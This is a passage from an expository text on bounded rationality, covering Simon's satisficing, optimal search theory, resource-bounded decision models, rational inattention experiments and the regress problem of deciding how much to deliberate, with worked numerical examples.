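An agent who suspects her list is incomplete could add a catch-all state, "something I have not thought of". Steele and Stefánsson consider a tenant deciding whether to buy a flat. Her table has columns for a higher rent, the same or a lower rent, and "???". Suppose she gives the last column a credence of 0.2. When she realises her landlord might sell, she can move 0.15 of this to "sold" and leave 0.05 for anything else she has not thought of. Her other credences stay the same, and she needs no special rule for growing awareness. The philosopher Chloé de Canson argues that a rational agent would always leave room for possibilities she has not thought of.

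Steele and Stefánsson doubt that the tenant can understand such a column. It is supposed to contain every possibility she hasn't listed, and she would need some grasp of the complete set to know what remains. They accept that people can have credences in vague claims, such as "the landlord will do something else that affects me", but that claim is still much narrower than "anything else at all".

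Even if she understands the column, she needs a utility for each of its cells. Suppose that the conservationist values eradicating the cactus at 100, a failed release at −10 and carrying on as before at 0. With a credence of 0.9 that the moth will eat the cactus, releasing it is worth 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 10 = 89. She now gives the catch-all a credence of 0.05. If x is the utility of releasing the moth in that state, and carrying on is still worth 0 there, the release is worth

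0.95 × 89 + 0.05x = 84.55 + 0.05x.

She should release the moth unless x is below −1,691. An ecological disaster might be that bad, but she doesn't know whether the cell contains one. If she enters the same utility for both options, the column has no effect on her choice. If she enters the worst result imaginable, almost any new venture will look too dangerous.

Experience offers a better basis. Steele and Stefánsson report that economists Simon Grant and John Quiggin base the *probability* of a catch-all on how often the agent's awareness has proved limited in the past. One could also estimate its utility from past surprises. The moth that Australia released against the prickly pear in the 1920s eradicated it, but some other introduced species turned out badly. With enough such cases, the conservationist could estimate how bad the surprises tend to be when people release a species, and whether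 pulling up cactus by hand brings fewer of them. The estimate will be least reliable for a technology with no close precedent.

She can also take into account that her awareness may grow. Steele and Stefánsson argue that people can plan for this even when they cannot describe what they will think of. If she keeps pulling up the cactus by hand this year, she can still release the moth next year, but once the moth has spread she may not be able to get rid of it. The more she expects to discover in the meantime, the stronger her reason to wait.

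## Satisficing and Simon's account of limited choice

The conservationist can put off releasing the moth, but she eventually has to act while her list of possibilities is still incomplete. In 1955, Simon proposed a model of choice for agents in this position, who consider only some of their options, know only some of the consequences and cannot do much calculation. The agent sets a standard, examines options until one meets it, and takes that one. Simon called the standard an aspiration level, a term from psychology, and from 1956 he called the procedure satisficing. Giarlotta and Petralia (2024) note in *Simon's bounded rationality* that the phrase "bounded rationality" came later, in 1957.

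### Good enough instead of best

The model keeps the parts of a decision table but asks less of each. The agent chooses from the options it considers, which may be only a few of those available. Each option has a set of possible outcomes, and in the simplest version every outcome has one of two values, 1 if it is satisfactory and 0 if it is not. The agent then takes two steps:

1. Find some outcomes that are all satisfactory.
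2. Find an option that can lead only to outcomes in that set.

The agent needs no probabilities, because every outcome that could follow is good enough.

Suppose the commuter at the ticket machine decides to spend no more than 125 euros this month. The monthly pass costs 120 however often she travels, so she buys it without calculating the cost of day tickets or opening the menu. She pays 20 euros more than the expected cost of books of ten. If her limit is 115 instead, the pass is too expensive and day tickets might cost 140, so no option she has considered is acceptable. This gives her a reason to open the menu, where she finds the books, which cost 110 at most. An agent that maximises expected utility over an incomplete table has no such reason to search further, since some option in the table always comes out best.

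Simon had a little evidence that people look for further options. He gave students and friends a problem in which one option could bring either a very large profit or ruin, with no way to work out the probability of either. They were very reluctant to keep to the options he had given them, and tried to invent safer ones.

The agent also saves effort on gathering information. It may start with only a rough idea of what each option leads to. It looks more closely only at options that seem likely to have satisfactory outcomes, and drops an option once it finds an unsatisfactory one. Simon thought that chess players choose middle-game moves this way. White finds a move that leads to a clearly won position if Black replies in a certain way, then checks Black's other replies. If one of them spoils the win, White considers a different move.

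In chess, with about 30 legal moves at each turn, sixteen moves, eight by each player, can be played in about 10²⁴ ways. Simon tried his procedure on two positions and had to examine fewer than 100 lines of play in each. Two positions are a small test, but he later cited Adriaan de Groot's studies of expert players, who seldom consider as many as 100 branches before moving. Simon pointed out that the saving depends on the player being able to recognise a good share of the winning positions as won, because otherwise the search has nothing to aim for.

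Simon's other main example is a man selling his house who regards $15,000 as an acceptable price. On a two-valued scale, offers of $16,000 and $25,000 are both satisfactory, yet any sensible seller would prefer $25,000. Simon replied to this objection that the seller often has to accept or refuse one offer before he hears the next, so he may never have both to choose from. The two-valued scale may also be a fair approximation if extra money matters much less to him above a certain point.

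If several options are satisfactory, the agent takes the first it finds. If none are, it can lower its aspiration level or search for more options. Simon suggested that more persistent agents rely more on searching. When good options are easy to find, the aspiration level rises. Simon admitted that this was "a vague principle" and gave no rule for how far or how fast the level should move.

### Goals that cannot be added up

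In his Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations* (Simon, 1978), Simon says he first ran into the problem of limited choice in Milwaukee in 1934–5. The school board and the public works department ran the city's playgrounds together and agreed on what they were for, but kept arguing about how to divide the money between upkeep and play supervisors. The textbook economic answer was to move money from one to the other until an extra dollar did equal good in both. The managers could not do this because nobody could measure what a dollar achieved in either. One side saw a playground as a patch of green in a grey city, and the other as a place where children played with adults' help.

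The 1955 model deals with such cases by giving each outcome a list of values. A person comparing jobs might list salary, climate and pleasantness of the work, and set a minimum for each. A job is satisfactory if it meets every minimum, so she doesn't have to decide how much salary a better climate is worth. The same method works for a committee, with one minimum per member. It also works for a single option with several possible outcomes, where the minimum is the least the agent will accept.

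The German economist Reinhard Selten developed this into a theory of how an agent with several goals adjusts its aspirations. *Reaching Good Decisions without Utility and Probability Judgements* (Selten, 2011) describes a version in which each goal has a scale of possible levels and the agent ranks the goals by urgency. Suppose a firm aims for a profit of 50 and a market share of 20 per cent, and finds that it can achieve both. Profit is more urgent, so the firm tries 60, which is feasible, then 70, which is not. It turns to market share and finds that it can reach 25 per cent with a profit of 60, but not 30 per cent. It can't raise either goal again, so it stops and carries out the plan. If its first aims had been out of reach, it would have lowered one chosen goal step by step until the combination became feasible.

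The firm's result depends on where it starts and which goal it tries first. It might instead have reached a profit of 50 with a share of 35 per cent, and the theory does not rank the two results. An economist would want to know which one the firm prefers, but according to Selten no such preference exists.

In one experiment, participants ran a simulated monopoly for fifty periods, knowing roughly what affected what but not by how much. They could choose their own goals, and in 92 per cent of cases their final set for a period included more than one. They mostly behaved as the theory predicts, raising exactly one goal when improvement was possible and lowering exactly one when their aims were out of reach. Participants who more often kept track of profit, quality and brand awareness together tended to earn more, and the best earned over 94 per cent of what someone who knew the market's equations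 could have earned. The software asked them to set aspiration levels and correctly told them what was feasible. The experiment therefore shows that people can use the procedure when somebody sets it up for them, but it is weaker evidence that firms use it unprompted.

### A creature looking for food

In the 1955 paper, Simon dealt mainly with the chooser and promised a sequel on the environment. In that sequel, published in 1956, he asked how simply a creature could choose and still survive. He imagined an animal whose only need is food, which lies in small heaps scattered at random. The animal can see a few moves ahead and can go for some time between meals. It wanders until it sees food, goes to it, eats, and rests until it is hungry again. It has no utility function and never compares one heap with another.

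Suppose, with invented numbers, that each move lets the animal see 1,000 new places and that one place in 10,000 has food. The chance that a move reveals no food is 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.905. If the animal can make 100 such moves before it starves, its chance of seeing no food in time is 0.905¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 22,000. If only one place in a million had food, that chance would be about 90 per cent. A rule that is almost perfectly safe in the first environment would therefore nearly always be fatal in the second, so nobody can judge the rule without knowing how common food is.

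Simon later made a related point in *The Psychology of Thinking*, using the example of an ant crossing a beach. The ant knows roughly where home is and deals with obstacles as it reaches them. Its path is irregular and hard to describe, but the complexity comes from the surface of the beach. An observer who looked only at the path might think the ant plans far more elaborately than it does.

### Substantive and procedural rationality

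In the 1970s, Simon distinguished two senses in which behaviour can be rational. It is *substantively* rational if it is appropriate to the agent's goals in the circumstances, and *procedurally* rational if it results from appropriate deliberation. *From substantive to procedural rationality* illustrates the difference with the search for the cheapest diet that provides enough protein, vitamins and minerals. The prices and contents of the foods determine the substantively rational answer, whoever is looking for it. Procedural rationality concerns how they look for it. Someone could find the cheapest diet by a lucky guess, without appropriate deliberation, or miss it despite a careful search.

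Simon remarks that a logically omniscient agent would have no use for the distinction between an answer and the method of finding it. For everyone else, the method can matter more. A salesman who wants the shortest round trip through 20 cities has about 6 × 10¹⁶ possible routes. Telling him to take the shortest one doesn't help unless he has a feasible way to find it, so a useful theory would tell him how to find a good route.

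Simon thought that people in business could make such problems manageable in two ways: by finding the best solution in a simplified model, or a satisfactory one in a more realistic model. He helped develop a rule of the first kind for setting a factory's production levels. It assumed that costs follow a quadratic curve, so the best plan was easy to compute and the factory needed to forecast only average sales. Nobody believed that real costs followed the curve exactly. Savage's small worlds are simplifications of the same kind. Simon counted optimising within a small world as a form of satisficing, because the result is at best good enough for the real world.

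### Is it only optimal search?

Many economists accept Simon's description of limited agents but deny that it requires a new theory. In 1961, George Stigler argued that a person shopping for a used car should keep looking until another search would cost as much as it is expected to save. On this view, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also associates with Kenneth Arrow, a satisficer is a utility maximiser who accounts for the cost of searching.

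The house seller shows how good this objection is. Suppose that each offer is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, that waiting for an offer costs 2, and that a refused buyer does not come back. Let r be the best acceptance price. The seller should be indifferent between taking an offer of exactly r and waiting, so waiting must also be worth r. If he waits, he pays 2. The next offer is above r with a probability of (100 − r)/100, and beats r by (100 − r)/2 on average. If it is below r, he refuses it and is back with a prospect worth r. Therefore

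r = r − 2 + (100 − r)²/200,

which gives (100 − r)² = 400 and r = 80.

| Acceptance price | Average number of offers | Average sale price | Average net of waiting costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 2.5 | 80 | 75 |
| 70 | 3.3 | 85 | 78.3 |
| 80 | 5 | 90 | 80 |
| 90 | 10 | 95 | 75 |

A satisficer with an aspiration level of 80 does what the optimal searcher does. Simon knew this, and in an appendix to the 1955 paper he proved that the best acceptance price on any day equals the expected sale price if the house does not sell that day and the seller sets his later prices optimally. With a fixed last day, the seller can work backwards. If waiting is free and he must take any offer on the third day, he can expect 50 then, so he should refuse less than 50 on the second day. His expected sale price if he does not sell on the first day is therefore 0.5 × 75 + 0.5 × 50 = 62.5, which is his best acceptance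 price that day.

Simon's reply concerns what the seller has to know. The seller can use the number 80 just by comparing it with each offer, but to derive it he must know the lowest and highest possible offers, how likely each amount in between is, what waiting costs, and that none of this will change. Simon calls this "virtually complete information" about the offers to come, and few people selling a house have it. If offers go no higher than 60, a seller who holds out for 80 will pay 2 for every offer and never sell, when the best minimum price to set would have been about 44.5.

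Simon's less informed seller starts with a high price, watches the offers and adjusts his price until he gets an offer he can accept. The next table shows results for sellers who start at 95 and cut their price by a fixed amount after each refusal. They do not know the range of offers or calculate probabilities.

| Seller | Average net if offers go up to 100 | Average net if offers go up to 60 |
|---|---|---|
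| Holds out for 80 | 80 | Never sells |
| Starts at 95, cuts by 1 | 75 | −35 |
| Starts at 95, cuts by 5 | 76 | 26 |
| Starts at 95, cuts by 10 | 74 | 32 |
| Knows the range and uses the best price | 80 | 44.5 |

If offers go up to 100, adjusting the price costs these sellers only 4 to 6 compared with the optimum. If offers stop at 60, the sellers who cut by 5 or 10 do much worse than an informed seller, but they still sell. Simon's seller would notice that no offer had come near his price and could lower it faster.

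The two theories can also predict different behaviour. After twenty low offers, a seller who knows the range keeps his price at 80, because the low offers are no evidence about the next one. A seller with an adjustable aspiration level will have lowered it. Defenders of Stigler can answer that an optimiser who is *unsure* of the range would treat low offers as evidence and lower his price too. He would, but he would then need credences about all the possible ranges, and would have to work out how each future offer might change them. The optimising account therefore fits the seller's behaviour only if we assume he can do a harder calculation than the one he was already unable to do.

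Simon accepted that adjustable aspirations might, in the long run, lead to the same choices as optimal search. The objection therefore holds for stable situations that the agent knows well. In other situations, it describes a result the agent would like to reach but not how to reach it. A further problem is whether an agent could instead calculate how much calculation is worthwhile.

### Where the level comes from

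A satisficer can justify any choice by setting a low enough standard. If the commuter had been willing to spend 150 euros, she could have bought any ticket on the first screen. Critics conclude that the aspiration level is arbitrary, and that the theory shifts the difficult part of the decision to setting that level, which it does not explain.

Sometimes the standard comes from outside, as in Simon's example of plans that must not use more workers or steel than a country has. A seller may also have a natural minimum, the price at which he would just as soon keep the house. In most other cases the standard comes from experience, and it can be useful without being very accurate. In the first table, any fixed price from 60 to 90 brings the seller at least 75 out of a possible 80.

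But experience can mislead. Someone who last sold a house in a boom will hold out too long, and someone used to poor offers will sell too cheaply, though both are following Simon's procedure. The result also depends on how fast the seller lowers the price. Cutting it by 1 works as well as cutting it by 5 when offers go up to 100, but leads to a large loss when they stop at 60. The 1955 paper gives the seller no way to choose between these speeds, so the complaint is justified to this extent.

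Judging which seller does better requires a measure that the sellers cannot apply. The tables rank them by expected net price, and calculating that requires knowing the true range of offers. Simon accepted this. He wrote that deciding whether one procedure is more rational than another usually requires constructing a broader standard that treats both as approximations. A theorist needs that standard to recommend a particular way of satisficing, although an agent can satisfice without it.

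### Describing choosers and advising them

In 1955 Simon mainly wanted to provide material for a descriptive theory of how people behave in firms and other organisations. He said that his assumptions rested on everyday experience and "casual empiricism". He also thought that his definitions might have normative value, particularly for problems too large for any computer. He still treated expected utility as the ideal. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he called it "objective rationality", and in 1957 he wrote of people who satisfice "because they have not the wits to maximize".

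By the 1970s the evidence for the description was better. Simon reports experiments in which people had to predict the next symbol in a random sequence that was 70 per cent X and 30 per cent O. Always guessing X is right 70 per cent of the time, but almost nobody did this. Most people looked for patterns and guessed X about 70 per cent of the time, which is right in only 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58 per cent of cases. This counts against maximising more clearly than it supports satisficing, since the participants had no obvious aspiration level. Studies of decisions inside companies bear on satisficing more directly. In his Nobel lecture, Simon claimed that these studies fitted bounded rationality reasonably well, but said there were too few of them.

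Data about whole markets rarely show whether people maximise utility. Economists often defend utility maximisation by citing its correct prediction that people buy less of a good when its price rises. But Gary Becker, a defender of the classical theory, showed in 1962 that many other decision rules, including quite irrational ones, predict this too, because a higher price reduces what people can afford. Simon therefore wanted economists to observe how people reach decisions. He also remarked that those who insisted that businesses maximise were content with theories that were merely good enough.

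Simon also came to offer advice, and called the mathematics of efficient computation a normative theory of procedural rationality. He expected advice and description to stay close together, provided people are as rational as their information and computing power allow. Better methods and faster computers change what a firm ought to do, and once firms adopt them, an accurate description of firms has to change too. His example was American companies that began using formal rules for when to reorder goods and appear to have kept much smaller stocks as a result.

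## Counting the cost of thinking

Simon's seller cuts his price after each refusal without working out whether another offer is worth waiting for. Economists who want to keep the rule of maximising expected utility prefer to count search and thought as costs. Under this approach, called optimisation under constraints, the agent looks for more information or thinks for longer only while the expected gain exceeds the cost. If an agent can work out what further thinking is worth, the theory can allow for the cost of calculation, as Savage wanted for a bet on a remote digit of pi.

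### Searching and deliberating

Stigler's theory of search started from the question of why dealers ask different prices for the same goods, such as coal and Chevrolets, when every buyer would prefer the cheapest. He explained the differences by the time and money it takes to find the cheapest dealer. In his model, a buyer decides in advance how many dealers to visit and then buys from the cheapest of them.

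Suppose a used car's price is equally likely to be anything from $5,000 to $6,000, and each visit to a seller costs the buyer $20. After n visits, the lowest price he has found is on average 5,000 + 1,000/(n + 1) dollars. A sixth visit lowers this average by about $24 and a seventh by about $18, so he should plan six visits. He can then expect to spend about $5,263, including the visits.

The economist Michael Rothschild objected in 1973 that a buyer who fixes the number of visits in advance ignores what he learns on the way. If the first dealer asks $5,010, visiting five more is a waste. In what McMillan and Rothschild call the classical search problem, the searcher pays a fixed cost for each random draw and decides after each one whether to continue. The car buyer should set a maximum price, just as the house seller set a minimum. With the best maximum, he spends an average of $5,200, including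 the cost of the visits, which is $63 less than if he planned six visits.

I. J. Good applied the same reasoning to thought. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he observed in 1952 that following the rules of rational behaviour takes time and effort, which real agents have an interest in reducing. He later distinguished type I rationality, which is maximising expected utility as if thinking took no time or effort, from type II rationality, which takes the time and effort of deliberation into account. A method of choosing that looks bad by the first standard can look good by the second. The psychologist Amos Tversky argued in 1969 that even a method that sometimes ranks options in a circle, violating von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions, might be better than a consistent one once we account for the difficulty of evaluating the options.

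### Charging for computation

*Decision Theory with Resource-Bounded Agents* (Halpern, Pass and Seeman, 2018) turns this idea into a formal theory. The agent chooses a program, which determines the action. The agent's utility depends on both the result and the program's "complexity", which can mean its running time, its memory use or the difficulty of thinking of it.

In Halpern and colleagues' main example, someone is given a number and asked whether it is prime. A right answer wins $1,000, a wrong one loses $1,000, and saying "pass" earns $1. Most people without a computer would pass on any large number. But of two very short programs, one that just prints "prime" and one that just prints "not prime", one is certain to win the $1,000 with almost no computation. The agent doesn't know which one, although arithmetic settles it. Their model therefore gives her credences over states that include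 mathematically impossible ones, in which a composite number is prime or a program stops sooner than it really would.

They also work out a version with smaller stakes. The number is below 2⁴⁰, a right answer is worth 10, passing is worth 1, and the agent loses 10 if her program takes more than 2²⁰ steps (about a million). Suppose she has a program that is certain to be right but may be slow. If her credence that it will finish in time is p, running it is worth 10p, so she should run it if p is above 0.1 and otherwise pass at once.

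When the theory accounts for computation, more kinds of information have value. Halpern and colleagues imagine a secret number, worth $1,000,000 to the agent, in a safe whose combination is 40 binary digits long. Someone offers to tell her the first 20 digits. These digits tell her nothing about the secret number, so they are worth nothing under the standard calculation. But they reduce the number of combinations she has to try from about a trillion to about a million. At one combination a second, trying them all would take 12 days instead of almost 35,000 years.

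Accounting for the effort of thinking can also explain behaviour that looks like bias. People often give too much weight to the first evidence they hear and ignore what comes later. Halpern and colleagues show that an agent will do this if taking in each piece of evidence requires a little effort, because at some point the effort outweighs the benefit of another piece. Suppose a juror starts from even odds and reads reports that each point to the truth with a probability of 0.7. A correct verdict adds 1 to her utility, and the effort of reading each report subtracts 0.02. She stops when the reports on one side outnumber those on the other by a set number.

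| Lead at which she stops | Probability of a correct verdict | Average number of reports read | Expected value after reading costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 1 | 0.68 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 3.4 | 0.78 |
| 3 | 0.93 | 6.4 | 0.80 |
| 4 | 0.97 | 9.3 | 0.78 |

She should stop when one side leads by three reports. Suppose a second juror follows the same policy but came to court with one report's worth of evidence for innocence. Both receive seven reports, two for innocence followed by five for guilt. The second juror reaches a lead of three after two reports, so she stops reading, 93 per cent confident of innocence. The first juror reads all seven and is 93 per cent confident of guilt. Both have followed the best policy for their costs, but the second would also have favoured guilt if she had read all seven reports.

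The juror's case also shows that the rule "think further only while the expected gain exceeds the cost" is easy to misapply. After she has read one report, the next has no value by itself, because she can do no better than keep her verdict, whatever it contains. The same is true of a single 80 per cent test in the doctor's case. A juror who counts only the gain from the next report will therefore stop after one and get 0.68 instead of 0.80. To apply the rule correctly, she has to evaluate whole plans for further reading, which is harder than reaching a verdict on the reports she already has.

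### Capping computation

The other way to model limited thought is to cap it, with no penalty for thinking below the cap. Halpern and colleagues trace this approach to the game theorist Abraham Neyman, and the approach of penalizing computation to Ariel Rubinstein. A capped agent is usually modeled as a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of internal states that moves between them as signals arrive. It can't count all the evidence it has received, because it would run out of states.

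Andrea Wilson worked out the best automaton for an agent who receives many signals about an unchanging fact and then makes one decision. Its states form a line, from near-certainty on one side to near-certainty on the other. It ignores every signal except the strongest one in each direction, and once it reaches either end it very rarely leaves. Like the two jurors, two such automata that start in neighbouring states can receive the same evidence and finish at opposite ends.

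Halpern and colleagues studied a world that changes. In each round the agent either plays safe and gets 0, or takes a risk and gets 1 in good times and −1 in bad times. Good and bad times switch with a probability of 0.001 per round. The agent sees one of four signals, but only when it takes the risk. Their automaton plays safe in its lowest state and takes the risk in the others. It moves up one state after the best signal and down one after the worst, ignores the other two, and occasionally leaves the lowest state to test whether times have improved. An agent that always knew whether times were good would average 0.5 per round. An automaton with five states averages more than 0.4, and one with two states more than 0.15, while choosing at random averages 0. Halpern and colleagues found the best rate for trying the risk again, since the automata do not work it out themselves.

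Capping thought and penalizing each step of it are closely related approaches, since one can imitate a cap by setting no penalty up to the limit and a prohibitive one above it. But when the stakes rise, an agent who faces a penalty for each step will think more, while an agent who has already reached a cap can't.

### A price for departing from the default

A theory that charges for thought needs a measure of how much thinking an agent has done. Ortega, Braun and colleagues (2015), in *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*, measure it by how far thinking moves the agent from what it would have done otherwise. Before it thinks, the agent would choose each option x with a default probability Q(x), which may reflect habit or earlier experience. After thinking, it chooses x with probability P(x). The distance between the two is the divergence

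D(P, Q) = Σ P(x) · log(P(x)/Q(x)),

where log is the natural logarithm. The divergence is zero if P and Q are the same and positive otherwise. The agent picks the P that maximises

Σ P(x)·U(x) − (1/β)·D(P, Q),

its expected utility minus the divergence at a price of 1/β per unit. A high β means that thinking is cheap.

To find the best P, let Z be the sum of Q(x)·exp(βU(x)) over all the options, and let P*(x) = Q(x)·exp(βU(x))/Z. The probabilities P*(x) add up to 1, and substituting them into the formula for the divergence gives

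Σ P(x)·U(x) − (1/β)·D(P, Q) = (1/β)·log Z − (1/β)·D(P, P*).

Only the last term depends on P. It is smallest when P = P*, so the agent should choose each option with a probability proportional to its default probability times exp(βU(x)).

Suppose that there are two options, worth 1 and 0, and that the default is to choose either with a probability of 0.5.

| β | Probability of choosing the better option | Cost of thinking | Expected utility minus cost |
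|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.11 | 0.62 |
| 5 | 0.99 | 0.13 | 0.86 |

At β = 0, the cost of thinking is infinite and the agent keeps to its default. As β grows without limit, the agent becomes a perfect maximiser. In between, the default still influences its choice. An agent whose default picks the better option one time in ten would choose that option with a probability of 0.23 at β = 1 and 0.94 at β = 5.

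The agent can choose with these probabilities without calculating Z. It draws an option at random from the default and accepts it with a probability of exp(β(U(x) − U*)), where U* is the highest utility any option could have. If it rejects the option, it draws again. In the example with β = 5, it always accepts the better option and accepts the worse one less than 1 per cent of the time, so it needs about two draws. Ortega and colleagues call U* an aspiration level and describe the procedure as satisficing. Adding options does not lengthen the search if the mixture of good and bad stays the same. But unlike Simon's satisficer, the agent needs to know the highest utility available.

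The logarithm in the cost comes from treating thought as a search. If acceptable options make up a share p of the default, an agent who samples from it at random needs 1/p draws on average. Ortega and colleagues require that the cost of a search depend continuously on p, that it rise as p falls, and that narrowing the options in two stages cost the same in total as doing it in one. Only a multiple of −log p meets these requirements. Finding a one-in-a-million option then costs only twice as much as finding a one-in-a-thousand option, although it takes a thousand times as many draws. This makes the formula a poor measure of cost if the agent is short of time and has to examine the options one after another. It fits better when the agent can examine many at once, as Ortega and colleagues' procedure allows.

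### Rational inattention

Christopher Sims brought a similar measure into economics in 2003, in a theory now known as rational inattention. His agent doesn't know the true state of the world and chooses how closely to look. The cost of looking depends on how much it reduces the agent's uncertainty, measured by entropy, −Σ p·log p. For an agent with two possible states and a credence of 0.5 in each, the entropy is 0.69. If looking leaves it with a credence of 0.73 in one of them, the entropy falls to 0.58. This reduction of 0.11 equals the divergence at β = 1 in the table above.

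If each unit of reduction lowers the agent's net utility by κ, the probability that it chooses an action in a given state is proportional to how often it chooses that action overall, multiplied by exp(u/κ), where u is the action's utility in that state. This is Ortega and colleagues' rule with β = 1/κ, except that the default is the agent's own average behaviour.

Dean and Neligh (2018), in *Experimental Tests of Rational Inattention*, tested the theory on students in New York. In one experiment, each screen showed 100 red and blue balls, and the student had to say whether 49 or 51 were red, which were equally likely. There was no time limit, so anyone willing to count could be right every time, but very few students did. A right answer added 5, 40, 70 or 95 percentage points to the student's probability of winning $40, and each student faced each reward 50 times. Dean and Neligh used probabilities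 as rewards because expected utility is linear in the probability of a prize, but not necessarily in the amount of money.

If students weigh rewards against *some* cost of attention, they should never become less accurate as the reward rises, and they should choose each answer more often when it is right. Dean and Neligh found no significant violation of either condition in 81 per cent of the students. Accuracy rose with the reward, which is also evidence against a fixed cap on attention.

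The entropy measure makes the much more exact prediction that the logarithm of the odds of being right should be proportional to the reward. For example, a student who is right 60 per cent of the time for 40 points should be right 51 per cent of the time for 5 points, 67 per cent for 70 and 72 per cent for 95. Most students responded to higher rewards less strongly than this. The measure also implies that, if the payoffs are the same, 50 red balls should be as hard to tell from 60 as from 51, but another experiment showed that the two tasks are not equally hard. In the version published in 2023, Dean and Neligh still conclude that the data do not fit costs proportional to the reduction in entropy.

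An agent that always looks equally hard, and sometimes makes mistakes, might also seem to be weighing effort against reward. Dean and Neligh ruled this out with a third experiment. Students could take 50 points for certain or, in one version, an option that gave 40 points if there were 49 red balls and 55 if there were 51. Counting was hardly worth the effort for a gain of 5 points. Dean and Neligh then added an option that gave 100 points for 49 red balls and nothing for 51. This made counting worthwhile, and students who counted 51 had reason to take the option that gave 55. Students chose that option *more* often after the new one was added, which should never happen if the amount of attention is fixed.

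These experiments support the idea that people attend more closely when doing so earns them more. They don't show that people choose the best amount of attention, because Dean and Neligh infer its cost from the students' choices. Chess with a clock offers a more direct test, since a player who thinks longer about one move has less time for the rest. In *A Check for Rational Inattention*, Howard (2024) used millions of moves from online games to compare the benefit of more time on the current move with the benefit of saving that time for later moves. Strong players thought until a little more time would have helped both equally. Weak players took too long over their moves, and players who were short of time also failed to divide it in the best way.

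### The regress argument

A chess player who calculates how long to think about a move spends time on that calculation. She could first calculate whether it is worthwhile, but this takes time too. Ortega and colleagues put the difficulty in symbols. If an agent maximises U − C instead of U, where U is utility and C is the cost of thinking, it still has to maximise a quantity perfectly. This takes further thinking, whose cost C leaves out. This may be the paradox that Savage suspected. The argument can be set out in five premises.

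1. Thinking about a choice has a cost, so how to think about it is a further choice.
2. The same is true of that further choice, and of every one after it.
3. A choice is rational only if it is the best one, with all costs counted.
4. A choice is rational only if the choice of how to think about it was rational as well.
5. Nobody can make the best choice at every level of an endless series.

If all five are true, no agent who finds thinking costly ever chooses rationally.

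Ortega and colleagues reject the claim that an agent has to choose how much to think. Their agent tries to maximise utility until something interrupts it at an unpredictable time, and then acts on the best answer it has. An observer can describe the result as the best compromise between utility and some cost, but the agent never calculates that compromise. This account fits the commuter whose train is about to leave, but not the juror, who is free to read another report.

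In 1991, the economist Barton Lipman rejected the last premise. Thorstad (2022) explains his approach in *Two paradoxes of bounded rationality*. The lowest problem in the series is what to do, the next adds the choice of how to think about that, the next adds the choice of how to choose a way of thinking, and so on. Under suitable conditions, the series converges to a single problem that contains the options from every level. The agent should take the best option in that problem, which determines what she should do at each lower level. If the best option is to satisfice, for example, she should do so without further deliberation. This shows that an endless series can have a best solution. But the series may have to continue past all the infinitely many numbered levels before it converges. Thorstad objects that the final problem has little to do with any that a person with limited powers could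 face.

Conlisk (1996), in *Why Bounded Rationality?*, argues that economists should count the cost of deliberation like any other cost. He takes seriously the regress of deciding how long to deliberate. *Cognitive Economics*, which credits him with emphasizing this problem, adds that working out how long to spend on a decision is almost always harder than the decision itself. But Conlisk also holds that a rule of thumb often gives an adequate answer with little effort when a more elaborate method would take too much. If that is true of choosing a car, it should be even truer of choosing how long to think about cars. This amounts to giving up the premise that a rational choice has to be the best one at every level. The philosopher Jon Elster explicitly rejected that premise and proposed that the agent should at some point stop deliberating and satisfice.

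Thorstad answers Elster that satisficing does not avoid the regress, because the agent still has to set an aspiration level, decide in what order to search and know when to adjust the level. A rule of thumb does not avoid it either, because somebody has to select the rule. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that satisficing needs no justification, but it is weaker against someone who claims only that people start with habits they did not choose and can reconsider a habit when it serves them badly.

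Thorstad himself rejects the fourth premise, that a choice can't be rational unless the agent chose rationally how to think about it. He judges each level separately. An act is rational if no other act has a higher expected utility, and a way of deliberating is rational if no other way has a higher expected utility once its costs are counted. Each problem then has its own solution, and an agent can solve one without solving the whole series. He adds that people probably face only the first few levels, since they can't deliberate about their own deliberation at many levels.

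Thorstad's main argument is that a rational way of thinking can produce an irrational answer or choice. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. Many intelligent people say that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Their habit of trusting quick answers may be the best one available, because checking every quick answer would take far too much effort. If a rational habit made its results rational, 10 cents would be a rational answer, yet people withdraw it as soon as someone points out the mistake. In another example, a traveller books the first hotel that costs less than $150, lies within five miles of her conference, and has three stars and breakfast. She passes over an excellent hotel for $100 because it is six miles away, and ends up in a barely acceptable one near her price limit. Thorstad says that her booking was irrational even though she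 deliberated rationally.

This avoids the conclusion that nobody ever chooses rationally, while keeping the standard of maximisation. It also means that a person can do all the thinking she should and still be irrational, which many followers of Simon would deny. The standard for acts is also incomplete until we specify which credences it uses. In the bet on pi, taking the sure 0.6 is rational by the credences of someone who can't compute the digit, but if the digit is 1, it is irrational by those of a logically omniscient agent.

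### What the optimiser has to know

Todd and Gigerenzer (2003), in *Bounding rationality to the world*, raise an objection that would hold even if the regress stopped after one step. Economists added search costs to their theory to make it more realistic, but an agent who calculates the best moment to stop searching has to foresee what further search would bring, what it would cost and what opportunities she would miss in the meantime. Todd and Gigerenzer call these "new kinds of omniscience" and conclude that optimisation under constraints can require more of an agent than unlimited rationality does.

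Limiting what the agents in these examples know about the world increases what they must know about how to search it. If the used-car buyer knew every dealer's price, he would only have to pick the lowest. Since he doesn't, he needs to know as much about the spread of prices as the house seller had to know about offers. The juror needs to know how reliable the reports are and has to compare every policy for reading them.

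We also cannot assume that people know what attention costs them. In *Is Attention Produced Optimally?*, Bronchetti, Kessler and colleagues (2023) gave people tasks that required attention and measured how much they would pay to make the tasks easier. People offered more when accuracy earned more, but the increase was smaller than it would have been if they had judged their attention costs correctly. Experience and feedback did not reliably correct this.

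The usual defence is that people behave *as if* they had solved the problem. The strong chess players in Howard's data give this some support, since they divided their time well and surely did not solve equations to do it. But the weak players did not divide their time well, so anyone who makes this defence must explain how people come to stop at the right moment, and the equations do not explain that. One possibility is long practice, and another is that somebody with more time and information does the optimising beforehand, as an engineer can for a machine.

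## Finding the best program for a limited machine

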